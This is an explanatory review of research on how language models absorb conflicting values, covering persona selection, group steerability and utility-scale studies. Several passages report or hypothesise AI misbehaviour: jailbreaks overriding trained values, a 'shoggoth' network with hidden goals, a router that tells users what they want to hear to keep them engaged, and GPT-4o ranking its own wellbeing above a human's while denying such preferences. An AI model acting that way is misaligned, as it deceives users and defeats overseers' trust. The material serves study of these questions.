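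A defender of the abundance argument could reply that a mistaken morality must eventually conflict with other things people know, such as who suffers, and that these conflicts make it harder to predict. In one of Krestnikov's side experiments, some texts included other calculations that depended on the falsely solved problems and could expose the mistake. The smallest models favoured the correct solution in 70.9% of pairs with these checks and 47.2% without them. But this experiment used only the comparison of pairs, which had proved misleading elsewhere, so the true effect may be much smaller. Moral views also face such tests less often than factual ones in ordinary text. For example, a reader who thinks abortion is killing can accept every fact in an article on the effects of a ban and still support the ban.

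The analogy may not hold, for several reasons. Krestnikov's largest model had 3.08 billion parameters and processed less than half of its training text, and the clearest results come from much smaller models. Commercial models might find regularities that these could not. The problems were also artificially neat, with both answers in the same format and in known proportions, whereas a sermon and a philosophy paper differ in far more than their conclusions. The test on encyclopaedia text used swapped names rather than a dispute that people care about. Most importantly, anyone repeating the study with moral views would first have to decide which views to mark as correct.

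### When a model can outperform the people it imitates

A model can sometimes be better than the best of the people it learns from, although frequency matching seems to rule this out. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Transcendence* by training models on records of online chess games, leaving out all players rated above a certain level. At a temperature close to zero, models trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, or up to 1300, played at a level of about 1500.

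The improvement depends on temperature. If each expert is equally likely to have supplied any given example, a model that matches frequencies averages the experts' probabilities. At T = 1, its expected score is therefore the average of theirs, which can't exceed the best expert's. A low temperature works like a majority vote. For example, three players might each find the best move in some position 40% of the time and otherwise make one particular blunder, different for each player. A model trained on their games gives the best move a probability of 40% and each blunder 20%. At T = 0 it plays the best move every time, even though each player blunders 60% of the time.

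If the three players all make the *same* blunder, the model gives that blunder a probability of 60%. At temperature 0 it makes the blunder every time, so it plays worse than any of the people it learned from.

Variety in the data therefore matters. A third chess model, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, did not outperform them. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in those players' moves and suggest that this left fewer errors to cancel. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later found a larger effect with invented facts. They simulated 100 writers who each knew a random 20% of the facts and had their own mistaken beliefs about the rest. A model trained on their output answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, but did little better than the writers at temperature 1.

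The idea that a majority can be right more often than its individual voters goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. According to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a majority vote helps with a choice between two options only if each voter is right more often than chance and the voters' errors are not too closely correlated. If 101 independent voters are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

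Even a small correlation between voters removes most of this gain. According to *Odds Law* (2026), if the correlation between voters is γ, the result of a vote by n people varies as much as if there were only n/(1 + (n − 1)γ) independent voters. With a correlation of 0.1, a million voters are equivalent to about ten independent ones. *Odds Law* also proves that when some circumstance makes most voters likely to be wrong together, adding voters does not correct the majority. Language models also make correlated errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voted on legal questions, and the majority was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

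On the moral questions that divide societies, people's answers cluster into sides rather than scattering randomly around a common answer, so a vote across the corpus goes to whichever side wrote more. If one side is mistaken, its members share the mistake, like the three chess players who made the same blunder, and there is no equivalent of a chess engine to determine which side that is.

Voting could still help where people share a principle and differ only in how carefully they apply it. Two people who both believe in keeping promises may disagree about whether a vague remark at a party was a promise, perhaps because one of them misread the story. Errors like this should mostly cancel, so a model might apply the principle more reliably than most of the people whose writing it learned from. But voting would not correct the principle itself. In a society that accepted slavery, most of the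 surviving text could share the same moral error, and a model trained on that text and sampled at a low temperature would produce defenses of slavery that express fewer doubts than the writers did.

Abreu and colleagues describe one way a model can learn the right answer even when most people share an error. If people write mainly about what they know, most of the text on each subject will come from those who understand it. With enough simulated writers, accuracy was nearly perfect, although each writer knew at most a tenth of the facts. The assumption is plausible for law, since lawyers write most of the text about it. It is harder to believe about abortion, where the people who write most include committed campaigners on both sides, and those who are unsure have less reason to write.

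## How a model separates conflicting views by inferring who is speaking

The 70/30 example assumed that the text contains no hints about who is writing, but real text is full of them. If a letter greets the parish and thanks the bishop for his visit, a reader can infer a good deal about the author's probable view of abortion before the letter reaches the subject. A model that uses such hints predicts the rest of the letter better than one that assumes the average split for every writer, so pretraining rewards using them.

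### The mixture formula

If the text could come from several kinds of speaker, the probability of an answer is

P(answer | context) = Σ P(speaker | context) × P(answer | speaker, context)

where the sum runs over all the possible speakers. P(speaker | context) is the probability that this speaker is the writer, given the text so far. P(answer | speaker, context) is the probability that this speaker would give the answer.

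Suppose the population that split 70/30 consists of two groups. Group A makes up 75% of the writers, and 90% of its members say yes. Group B makes up the other 25%, and 10% of its members say yes. The overall share of yes answers is still 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. But a model that can identify the writer's group can predict 90% or 10% instead of 70%, which lowers its minimum average loss from 0.611 nats to −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325 nats. Nearly half of the original loss came from uncertainty about who was speaking, and a model can remove that part by learning to tell the groups apart, even though nobody has labelled them.

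Usually the model has only a clue about which group the writer belongs to. Suppose a phrase is nine times as likely in group B's writing as in group A's. Before the phrase appears, the odds are 3 to 1 that the writer belongs to A. Afterwards they are 9 to 3, or 3 to 1, that the writer belongs to B. The probability of "yes" falls to 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30. A second, independent clue of the same strength lowers it to about 0.13, close to group B's own figure of 0.10.

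| Clues pointing to group B | Probability that the writer is in B | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 70% |
| One | 75% | 30% |
| Two | 96% | 13% |
| Writer's group known for certain | 100% | 10% |

An opinion can also be a clue to the writer's group. In this example, members of group B are nine times as likely as members of group A to say "no". If the groups divide in the same way on a second question, a writer who has said "no" to the first will probably say "no" to the second, and the model should lower its probability of "yes" on the second from 70% to 30%. A model can therefore keep each writer's opinions consistent even though the writers in the corpus disagree with each other.

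Learning to recognise a group reduces a model's average loss less when the group is small. If group B made up only 1% of the writers, recognising its members would reduce the loss by 0.017 nats rather than 0.286. A model therefore gets a much weaker training signal for learning what a small group thinks, and has less text to learn it from.

*R²A* (2026), a paper on making models follow personas, calls the two factors in the formula persona selection and persona realisation. A model can fail at either. It might mistake a Nigerian bishop for an American one, or identify him correctly and still get his opinions wrong. The formula describes the model's behaviour, and the network need not have separate parts for the two.

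### Evidence that models infer the speaker

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested the idea on an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed a different set, and the rest believed everything in both, including the contradictions. Each of the 10,000 documents listed ten statements by one unnamed author. Andreas trained a small network on these documents and had it generate new ones. About a third of the new documents fitted the first set of beliefs, a third fitted the second, and 36% mixed the two, much as in the original. Halfway through a document, a simple classifier could identify the type of author from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. Andreas could also choose the type of author by fixing the network's starting state, and the network then wrote from the chosen set of beliefs 89% of the time.

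Product reviews are a more natural example, since customers contradict each other about whether a product is good. Andreas describes an earlier experiment by Radford and colleagues, who trained a network on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. One number inside the network predicted with 92% accuracy whether a film review was positive or negative. Setting that number high or low changed the tone of the reviews the network wrote.

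Older models could get these inferences badly wrong. In one of Andreas's samples from a version of GPT-3, the narrator says they never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, but also that their mother always made it for them as a child.

In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) looked at whether the inference follows the formula. They trained small networks on sequences of rolls from loaded dice, without saying which die had produced each sequence. With three dice, the network's internal state was roughly a weighted mix of three directions, one for each die, and the weights closely followed the correct probabilities as the rolls accumulated. When they changed the weights by hand, the network's predictions changed to match.

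They then gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open assistant, a list of statements by one of three personas. The model put a weight of one third on the right persona with no statements and 0.95 after 128. The correct probabilities can't be calculated for real personas as they can for dice, so this shows that the model shifts its weight toward the right persona, but not that it does so at the right rate. Most users also reveal far less about themselves than 128 statements would.

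Yan and colleagues also found that networks trained on a large number of dice could predict rolls of dice that were not in their training data, based on the rolls they were shown. If language models do something similar with people, they could imitate someone with a combination of views that no writer in the corpus held, such as vegetarianism, monarchism and opposition to zoning.

### The persona selection model

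In September 2022, the pseudonymous writer janus published *Simulators*, an essay that made a broader version of Andreas's argument. As Scott Alexander explains on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, earlier theorists had debated whether it was safest to build an AI that pursues a goal, one that follows orders or one that answers questions. janus argued that a language model is instead a simulator, which can produce characters of all these kinds and many others, and that a character's goals do not belong to the simulator.

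Assistants seem to be a counterexample, because Claude or ChatGPT behaves like much the same character in most conversations. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, offer an explanation, which they say is not original to them. All three work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. On their account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many personas, and post-training then supplies evidence about one of them, the Assistant. Each training example makes characters who would have given that answer more probable and those who would have answered differently less probable. This narrows the range of possible Assistants without reducing it to one, and a conversation can shift it further. On this view, one should predict the system's behavior by asking how the Assistant would act.

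In the mixture formula, post-training mainly changes the probability the model assigns to each speaker. People's opinions on different moral questions are correlated, so an assistant trained to take one side on a contested question may also express other opinions common on that side, including some its developers never considered.

Several odd results fit this account. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, a model trained to use archaic names for birds began to answer other questions as if it were in the nineteenth century, and stated that the United States had 38 states. Similarly, a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can start to behave badly in other ways. Assistants also describe themselves as human without being trained to. Claude has written of "our ancestors" when explaining why people crave sugar, and a Claude model that ran a vending machine business told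 a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie.

But a theory that explains behaviour by finding a suitable character can fit many different results. If the model trained on bird names had kept answering like a modern person, one could have said that it had inferred a birdwatcher who liked old books. The theory more naturally predicts the nineteenth-century answer, but most of these behaviours were known before anyone used the theory to predict them.

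Stronger evidence comes from inside the networks. Lu and colleagues, whom Marks and colleagues cite, found an internal direction that separates the Assistant from other characters. This direction existed before post-training, when it seemed to represent helpful, professional humans. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that base models encode emotion as well as the assistants built from them do.

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) tested the persona selection model directly. They took 17 snapshots of OLMo-3 from different points in its pretraining and had each one write about an evil character and a harmless one. They then subtracted the network's average internal state in the harmless case from its average in the evil case to get a "persona vector" for evil. They did the same for sycophancy, rudeness and humour. Adding one of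 these vectors to the network's internal state while it writes should strengthen that trait in the text.

Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, although humour barely emerged by the end. Vectors from these early snapshots still worked on the finished assistant, so post-training had kept the model's representation of an evil character but made the character less likely to appear, mostly during preference training. But Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied only four broad traits, and a contested moral outlook might take much longer to learn than rudeness.

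*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) added to a model's pretraining data an assistant that cited the articles of a constitution, a written statement of its values. The researchers removed every example that cited certain articles from the post-training data. The finished assistant cited those articles anyway, so it must have learned them in pretraining. But the rate of misaligned behaviour fell only when the post-training examples matched the persona from pretraining, which suggests that a persona in the pretraining text does little good unless post-training selects it.

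### What the persona selection model leaves open

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant's character explains everything an assistant does, and they describe a range of possibilities. At one extreme is the "shoggoth", a network that has alien goals of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask. At the other extreme, the network runs the character much as an operating system runs a program, and any goals belong to the character. In between is a "router", a simple mechanism that chooses between personas. If developers trained an assistant to keep users talking, a router could learn to switch to whichever persona a given user found most engaging, even if no persona aimed to keep users talking. Such a router could also tell people on each side of a moral dispute what they wanted to hear, without any of the personas being insincere.

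One of their experiments counts against the simplest version of the operating system view. They wrote a message in which a user offers two tasks and tosses a coin to choose between them, cut it off just before the result, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the user's text. When heads meant a probability puzzle and tails meant helping to poison a city's water, the model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants it favoured the task that the Assistant prefers, whereas its base model usually gave each side about 50%. The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected the user's text. Marks and colleagues think this could mean that the network has preferences of its own, or that the Assistant's traits have leaked into the other characters it simulates.

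In other cases the assistant behaves like a base model. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation formatting, it treated the request as a line in a computer file and wrote the rest of the file.

The internal evidence may also be biased toward features that survive from pretraining, because researchers may find them easier to interpret than features that post-training creates. Marks and colleagues expect that much longer post-training could create goals that belong to no persona, but they did not notice their theory becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

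### How well models imitate groups

If a model learned every speaker's views accurately, conflict in the training text would do little harm to its *knowledge* of values. It could report what Indonesians, Swedes or retired miners think, and how much the members of each group disagree. Steerability is how well a model can be made to express the views of a named group or person. Researchers usually test it by telling the model to answer a survey as a member of the group.

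Changing the model's answers in this way is easy, but the changes are often wrong. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared open models with American survey data. When two groups of people differed on a question, the models got the direction of the difference right only 57% to 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Two halves of the human sample agreed on the direction 95% of the time, so noise in the survey explains little of the failure.

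A model that reacts strongly to a persona may imitate people less accurately than one that reacts weakly. Zhou and colleagues compared versions of the same model before and after post-training. In six of eight comparisons, the version that responded more to personas, always the post-trained one, matched human answers less well. Most of this shortfall came from overconfidence. Adjusting each model's temperature to fit human data almost removed the difference between versions, but could not help where a model had the direction of a group difference backwards. Even after this adjustment, the models closed only 12% to 29% of the gap between a 50/50 guess and the real distribution of answers.

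Models also make groups too uniform. Williams and colleagues had Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, answer 193 questions from the World Values Survey as a member of each of ten groups, 500 times per question. The groups included Germans, women, conservatives and old people. For nine of the ten groups, taking on the persona brought the model's average distribution of answers closer to the human one. But it usually reduced the variety of answers, which was already too low without a persona, and the model often gave the same stereotyped answer almost every time. In the earlier example, nobody in group B would ever say yes, although 10% of them do.

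The mixture formula doesn't predict this, because a model that matched frequencies within each group would still express the group's minority views some of the time. Post-training is probably part of the reason, since it generally narrows the range of answers. The wording of the instruction may also contribute. Most conservatives rarely write "as a conservative", and those who do are often making a political point. Other text that uses the label comes from their opponents. A model asked to speak as a conservative may therefore draw more on campaigners and caricatures than on the ordinary conservatives in its corpus, who write mainly about everyday life.

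Williams and colleagues also tested OpinionGPT, a version of the same model fine-tuned separately for each group on Reddit posts by its members. It matched the overall distribution of answers better than the persona instructions did for eight of the ten groups. Its answers were also more varied, often so varied that they exaggerated disagreement within groups. It represented Middle Eastern and old people less well than others, perhaps because they write little on Reddit, although the study did not measure how much text each group supplied. That explanation would fit the low reward a model gets for learning a small group.

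Neither method fully captured how values go together. Williams and colleagues calculated how the groups' average answers to each pair of questions varied together, and compared the pattern in the models' answers with the pattern in human answers. The correlation between the two patterns was 0.63 with persona instructions and 0.59 with fine-tuning, compared with almost exactly 1 between two halves of the human sample. For broad topics, such as religion and politics, the correlations were only 0.36 and 0.45. A model can therefore get a group's answers to separate questions roughly right and still miss the outlook that connects them.

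All of these are small models, and larger ones may do better.

### Imitating one person

An individual should in some ways be easier for a model to imitate than a group, because the model does not have to reproduce a spread of opinion and a researcher can supply far more evidence. Zhou and colleagues cite work by Park and colleagues, who used interviews to simulate 1,000 real people. An interview gives a model many more clues to a person's views than a description such as "a woman from Ohio", which gives only gender and state.

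More information also makes each fact less influential. When Zhou and colleagues added a single trait to a full profile of a person, base models changed their answers only 2% to 10% as much as when they saw the trait alone. Some of this is reasonable, since a person's religion is weaker evidence of their politics once their voting record is known. But the model could also give too little weight to a trait that sets someone apart from similar people, and would then answer like a typical member of that person's groups.

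### Whether a model that can switch personas has values

Andreas argues that when people with incompatible beliefs wrote a model's training text, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to believe anything. Beliefs exist only for the speaker it is imitating at the time. The same seems true of a base model's values, since it will argue either side of the abortion debate.

Opinions differ more about assistants. In 2025 JD Pressman, who writes about AI, argued that developers had basically solved the "value loading problem", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom posed in 2014. The problem is how to get an AI system to take on human values as its own before it becomes too capable to correct. Pressman argued that developers can now put a good representation of human value judgments into a machine and have the machine judge and act by it. He did not think this solved alignment as a whole.

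Gavin Leech, an AI researcher, replied by pointing to jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to behave in ways its developers trained it to avoid. Every current language model is vulnerable to them. Leech argued that if text alone can make a system abandon its values, it has not internalised them. He accepted that assistants understand human values to some extent and act on them by default, but he called this a weak preference. He also suggested that models may have no values at all and only simulate personas that do. In that case, alignment training just makes one persona much more likely to appear.

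Pressman conceded that "solved" was probably an overstatement, and said he should have written that models generalise human values, not that they internalise them. He pointed out that he can describe the values of people he disagrees with, and that a good description is useful even to a system that doesn't hold the values firmly, because it could guide or check another part of the system. He also compared a language model to a person's subconscious, which might say all kinds of nasty things if the rest of the mind were stripped away. On this view the language model is one component, and other components could stop it from acting on a bad persona.

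The concession weakens the claim considerably, because the claimed success is now mainly in knowing values, not in adopting them. A model that has learned from everybody can describe many sets of values, so someone still has to choose which one should guide it.

Leech's standard, however, is very strict. People act against their values when they are drunk, frightened or swayed by a persuasive friend, and nobody concludes that they never had any. It seems more useful to treat internalisation as a matter of degree, and to ask how much it takes to change a model's behaviour and on which questions. An assistant that stayed honest under heavy pressure but changed its view of abortion when a user mentioned a parish in Lagos would have a firm commitment to honesty and hardly any view of its own about abortion.

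Researchers can also look for preferences that stay the same when the persona changes. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had two open models choose between pairs of tasks. They used the default Assistant's choices to find an internal direction that predicted how much the model favoured a task. They then told the model to act as other characters, including an evil one whose preferences had a slight negative correlation with the Assistant's (−0.15). Scores along the Assistant's direction still partly predicted the evil character's choices (a correlation of 0.24). In the smaller model, Gemma-3-27B, pushing the network's state along this direction could make all the characters choose almost any task. In freely written answers, the same push seemed to make the evil character more evil.

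The personas thus appear to share part of the mechanism for preferring one thing to another, but each has its own likes and dislikes. Gilg and colleagues looked for an underlying set of preferences that all the personas leaned towards, as one would expect if a single agent were playing them all, and found no clear sign of one. Their method could have missed it, and they tested choices between tasks, not moral judgments. But the result fits the view that an assistant's values belong to the character it is playing. If so, how far one can rely on those values depends on how reliably training and context produce that character.

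## Whether a model's stated values form a consistent whole

Even if training reliably produces the same character, that character's values could be inconsistent. People often contradict themselves about values, and a model trained on text from millions of them has learned from far more conflicting views than any one person holds.

To test whether a model's stated values are consistent, researchers reword a question, translate it, or change it from multiple choice to an essay prompt, and see whether the answer changes. They also look for cycles, in which a model prefers a pay rise to a holiday, a holiday to a car, and a car to a pay rise. Finally, they compare the values a model states in the abstract with the choices it makes in particular cases.

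Asking exactly the same question again is a much weaker check, since a model that answered "A" to everything would pass. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) had 31 models answer a survey in the role of the same 30 people, 20 times over. On a standard measure of repeatability, 23 of the models did at least as well as human respondents, though the paper points out that a model can answer consistently without answering like a human.

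### Fitting a scale to a model's choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case that language models have coherent values. They collected 500 short descriptions of outcomes, including the gift of a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid strike. They showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. Because the order of the options affects some models' answers, they asked about each pair ten times in each order.

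They then fitted a utility scale to the answers. The method gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ². It treats each answer as if the model had drawn a utility for both outcomes from bell curves and picked the higher one. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If x has an average utility 1 higher than y, and their variances add up to 1, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. For 500 outcomes, the method estimates 1,000 numbers from about 9,000 pairs. If the preferences are coherent, the scale should also predict choices between pairs that played no part in the fitting.

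Mazeika and colleagues report that the scale predicted the more frequent choice in 92.0% of these held-out pairs for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, and in 50.3% for a simulated model that chose by coin toss. Across 23 models, those that did better on a general knowledge test tended to fit a scale better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from coin tosses.

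The scales also predicted some answers in other formats. Larger models tended to value a gamble at close to the average utility of its possible results. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. A simple classifier could also estimate the utilities from the internal states of larger open models.

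The good fit may be due to easy comparisons, since the list contains both a kayak and an asteroid strike. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure on seven newer models with one kind of outcome at a time. Even for policy proposals, on which people disagree a good deal, the scales predicted 92.1% of held-out choices.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models have value systems in a meaningful sense and do not merely parrot opinions. However, they found that the utilities of larger models are more alike, and they suggest overlapping pretraining data as the reason. This similarity would be consistent with models absorbing the dominant values in their data or working out coherent values of their own.

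### Exchange rates between lives

The most widely discussed result concerns the value of human lives. For each nationality, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve U(N) = a ln N + b, where N is the number of lives and a and b are constants. They then calculated how many lives of one nationality had the same utility as a given number of another. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives had the same utility as the life of one atheist. GPT-4o also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny such preferences when asked about them directly.

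These ratios are easy to misread. If the two curves have the same slope, the exchange rate is

N(American) / N(Japanese) = exp((b(Japanese) − b(American)) / a)

so it depends on how little the model responds to numbers as well as on how much it favours one nationality. Suppose that saving ten times as many people adds half a unit of utility, and that Japanese lives are half a unit ahead at equal numbers. The exchange rate is ten to one. Yet if the variances add up to 1, the model would choose the Japanese group only 69% of the time when the groups were the same size. If its response to numbers were half as strong, the same 69% preference would produce an exchange rate of a hundred to one.

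Economists who ask people what they would pay for public goods check for this problem with a scope test, which tests whether people value a larger good at least as much as a smaller one that it contains. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) argues that such tests work just as well for language models, because they require only a prediction about what should change an answer, not a known true answer. For the exchange rates, how much the answers change with the numbers matters as well as the direction in which they change.

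Another difficulty is that the question asks which state of the world the model would prefer, not whom it would save. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that each outcome is a piece of news whose value depends on what the model already assumes. A model that believed cancer had already been cured might place little value on hearing that it had been. News that a thousand people in some country survived a deadly illness also implies that a thousand people there caught it. A model could prefer one such report to another without valuing the people differently, so the ratios are weak evidence about how GPT-4o would advise a hospital or a government.

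Some moral views fit poorly on a utility scale. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to kill an innocent person does not think any amount of money or goods would justify it. Mazeika and colleagues concede that a scale can represent such a rule only awkwardly, with infinite values.

### Answers that change with the wording

Much of the evidence against coherence comes from surveys. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023), Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied how 43 models answered multiple-choice questions. They shuffled the order of the answers separately from the letters attached to them, to distinguish a bias towards the first answer from a bias towards the letter A. Every model had both kinds of bias on most questions. Larger models had considerably less order bias, but letter bias was common at every size.

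*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) examined a popular political questionnaire of 62 statements. Most earlier studies had forced models to choose one of the listed answers. Models gave substantially different answers when they weren't forced to choose, and the method of forcing also mattered. Rewording a statement or letting the model reply in its own words could also change the answer. The effect of letting models reply in their own words is probably the most important in practice, since few users ask an assistant to choose from a list of answers.

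Surveys of models' cultural values have similar problems. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, identified three assumptions behind these surveys: that a model's similarity to a culture doesn't depend on how the test is designed, that similarity on a few issues predicts similarity on others, and that a prompt can reliably make a model represent a particular culture. They tested five leading models and found cases where each assumption failed, according to *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026).

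Some evidence from varying the wording of questions supports coherence. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, put 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics to GPT-4o and several open models. The models' answers were relatively consistent across paraphrases, related questions, formats and four languages. They were less consistent on controversial topics, such as euthanasia, than on uncontroversial ones, such as Thanksgiving in the United States.

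Moore and colleagues also found that base models were more consistent than fine-tuned ones. A model can be consistent in this sense without holding a view, since a base model that answered yes 70% of the time under every wording would have a perfectly stable distribution of answers but no position of its own. The finding therefore does not rule out that post-training produces a character with settled views. The fine-tuned models were more like the study's 165 human participants, whose consistency also varied by topic.

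Rewording questions seems to change a model's broad tendencies less than its individual answers. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites work by Rozado in which models leaned in the same political direction on various questionnaires.

### Tests on newer models

Research from 2026 supports both sides. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found almost no cycles in models' economic choices, and models nearly always preferred more of a good thing to less. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, offered 20 models a choice between two tasks and made them carry out the one they chose. More capable models had fewer cycles and stronger preferences. But several models also had a large bias towards one position, which Wang and colleagues had to remove statistically. All 20 models tended to avoid questions that asked for an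 ethical judgment, so their orderly preferences about tasks are little evidence of which judgment they would make.

Forcing a choice can also create a preference where a model has none. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, by choosing between them in pairs, and compared this stated ranking with the one implied by the models' decisions in 3,000 dilemmas. When the models could also answer "equal" or "depends" to the questions about pairs of values, they did so between 48.2% and 100% of the time.

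Leaving out those undecided answers made stated values match decisions much more closely. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the correlation between the two rankings rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. When Mahajan and colleagues also allowed undecided answers in the dilemmas, the correlation for many models fell to around zero or below, because few firm choices remained.

"Depends" is often a sensible answer. For example, whether truthfulness matters more than privacy surely depends on whose secret it is. The utility scale can represent indifference by giving two outcomes the same utility, but it cannot represent a preference that reverses with the circumstances. A model that answered "depends" for good reasons might have more coherent values than one that always picked truthfulness.

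A model's concrete decisions may be a more stable measure of its values than its questionnaire answers. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) gave models five rewordings of each task. Across these versions, scores on a standard values questionnaire typically varied by 9.3% of their average, compared with 2.5% for decisions in described scenarios.

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the preferences that fit a scale so well also motivate a model. They told each model that it was competing to write the best essay, grant summary, incident report or translation, and that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if it won. Other models judged the texts without knowing the promised outcomes. Texts written for an outcome the writer ranked high beat texts written for one it ranked low in only 51.2% of comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The judges could detect differences in effort, since in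 76.8% of comparisons they preferred the text whose writer had simply been urged to do well.

This is a serious problem for the idea that a utility scale describes a model's goals. But models may have preferences about outcomes and also a habit of doing every assignment properly. We would want the same habit in a translator, who should work equally hard whichever charity benefits. The habit has limits, because offering to fund something harmful led to worse work than offering nothing. Zhou and Ackerman also cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did predict their advice about donations.

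### How unreliable answers can produce an orderly scale

The case for coherence rests mostly on averages over many answers, and the case against it mostly on changes in single answers. These are compatible. Suppose a model's utilities for a new library, a park and a car park are 2, 1 and 0, and that being listed first adds 1.5 to any of them. With variances that add up to 1 for each pair, the formula gives these probabilities:

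| Choice | When listed first | When listed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library over park | 99% | 31% | 65% |
| Park over car park | 99% | 31% | 65% |
| Library over car park | 100% | 69% | 85% |

The averages rank the three outcomes without a cycle. But if a town councillor asked the model just once to choose between the library and the park, it would usually pick whichever one the councillor named first.

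When GPT-4o was offered $3,000 or a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It always chose the money when the amount was $10,000, and always chose the car when the amount was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model answers "A" in both orders when it is indifferent but must answer. Across many models, averaging over both orders made the scale fit better, as this explanation predicts. The car example makes this explanation fairly convincing for GPT-4o, but averaging would also cancel out a position bias strong enough to override a real preference.

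Researchers can average over the order of two options because there are only two orders, but they can't test every way to word a question. Mazeika and colleagues compared utilities across seven languages and several changes of punctuation, phrasing and labels, and found high correlations for GPT-4o and its smaller version. This is good evidence that the broad ranking is robust. But even when the correlation over hundreds of outcomes is high, outcomes with similar utilities can change places, and disputed moral questions may well involve such close comparisons. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) describes earlier work by Rozen and colleagues in which the apparent consistency of models' values depended strongly on how the researchers asked about them.

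Someone who wants to know how a model will treat millions of users can learn a lot from the average of its answers, but the average matters less to a user with one difficult decision, who gets one answer to one wording.

### Distinguishing one set of values from many speakers

A good fit to a utility scale does not show that the values belong to a single character. The formula treats each answer as a random draw, but the randomness could come from which speaker the model imitates. Suppose the model imitates a different speaker in every conversation. Each speaker has fixed and perfectly consistent utilities, and these vary between speakers according to the same bell curves. Researchers who asked one question per conversation would see exactly the same percentages as for one character whose judgments fluctuate.

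The pooled choices of two groups with opposite values can look like the choices of one person with consistent values. If 75% of speakers rank x above y above z, and 25% have the reverse ranking, the pooled choices favour x over y, y over z and x over z, each by 75 to 25. Mazeika and colleagues scored their scales on whether they predicted the more frequent choice, so a scale that put x above y above z would be right about all three pairs, even though a quarter of the speakers hold the opposite ranking.

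GPT-4o probably does not imitate a new speaker each time, sampled according to how often such speakers appear in the training text. It chose the same outcome about 90% of the time on average, which is more often than one would expect on disputed questions if its choices matched the frequency of views in the text. But many of the 500 outcomes are not in dispute, and post-training may have narrowed a varied population of speakers to its most common type.

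A better test is to ask the model several disputed questions in the same conversation, and to repeat this over many conversations. In the United States, for example, people's views on gun control correlate with their views on abortion, although neither view implies the other. If a model imitates a different speaker in each conversation, its answer about guns should predict its answer about abortion, whereas if it has one set of values and its answers vary only through random noise, the two answers should be unrelated across conversations.

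Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, proposes a measure that could help test for consistency. Like the comparison that Williams and colleagues made for groups, it checks whether a model's answers to different questions correlate as people's do. He recommends taking dozens of samples per question. A close match is a success for a researcher who wants to simulate a realistic population, but in an assistant that supposedly has its own values, it would suggest that the answers reflect many people's differing values instead of one consistent set.

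The test should also include incidental clues to the user's background, such as the parish in Lagos, which should not change the answer. Researchers would need to allow "depends" as an answer, ask what it depends on, and then check whether the model applies the same conditions elsewhere.

The same utilities should also predict answers to different kinds of question. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested this on models' estimates of what a traveller would want. It asked about flights, apartments and hotel rooms in several ways, and found that no single set of dollar values could explain all the answers. The same method would work for a model's own preferences.

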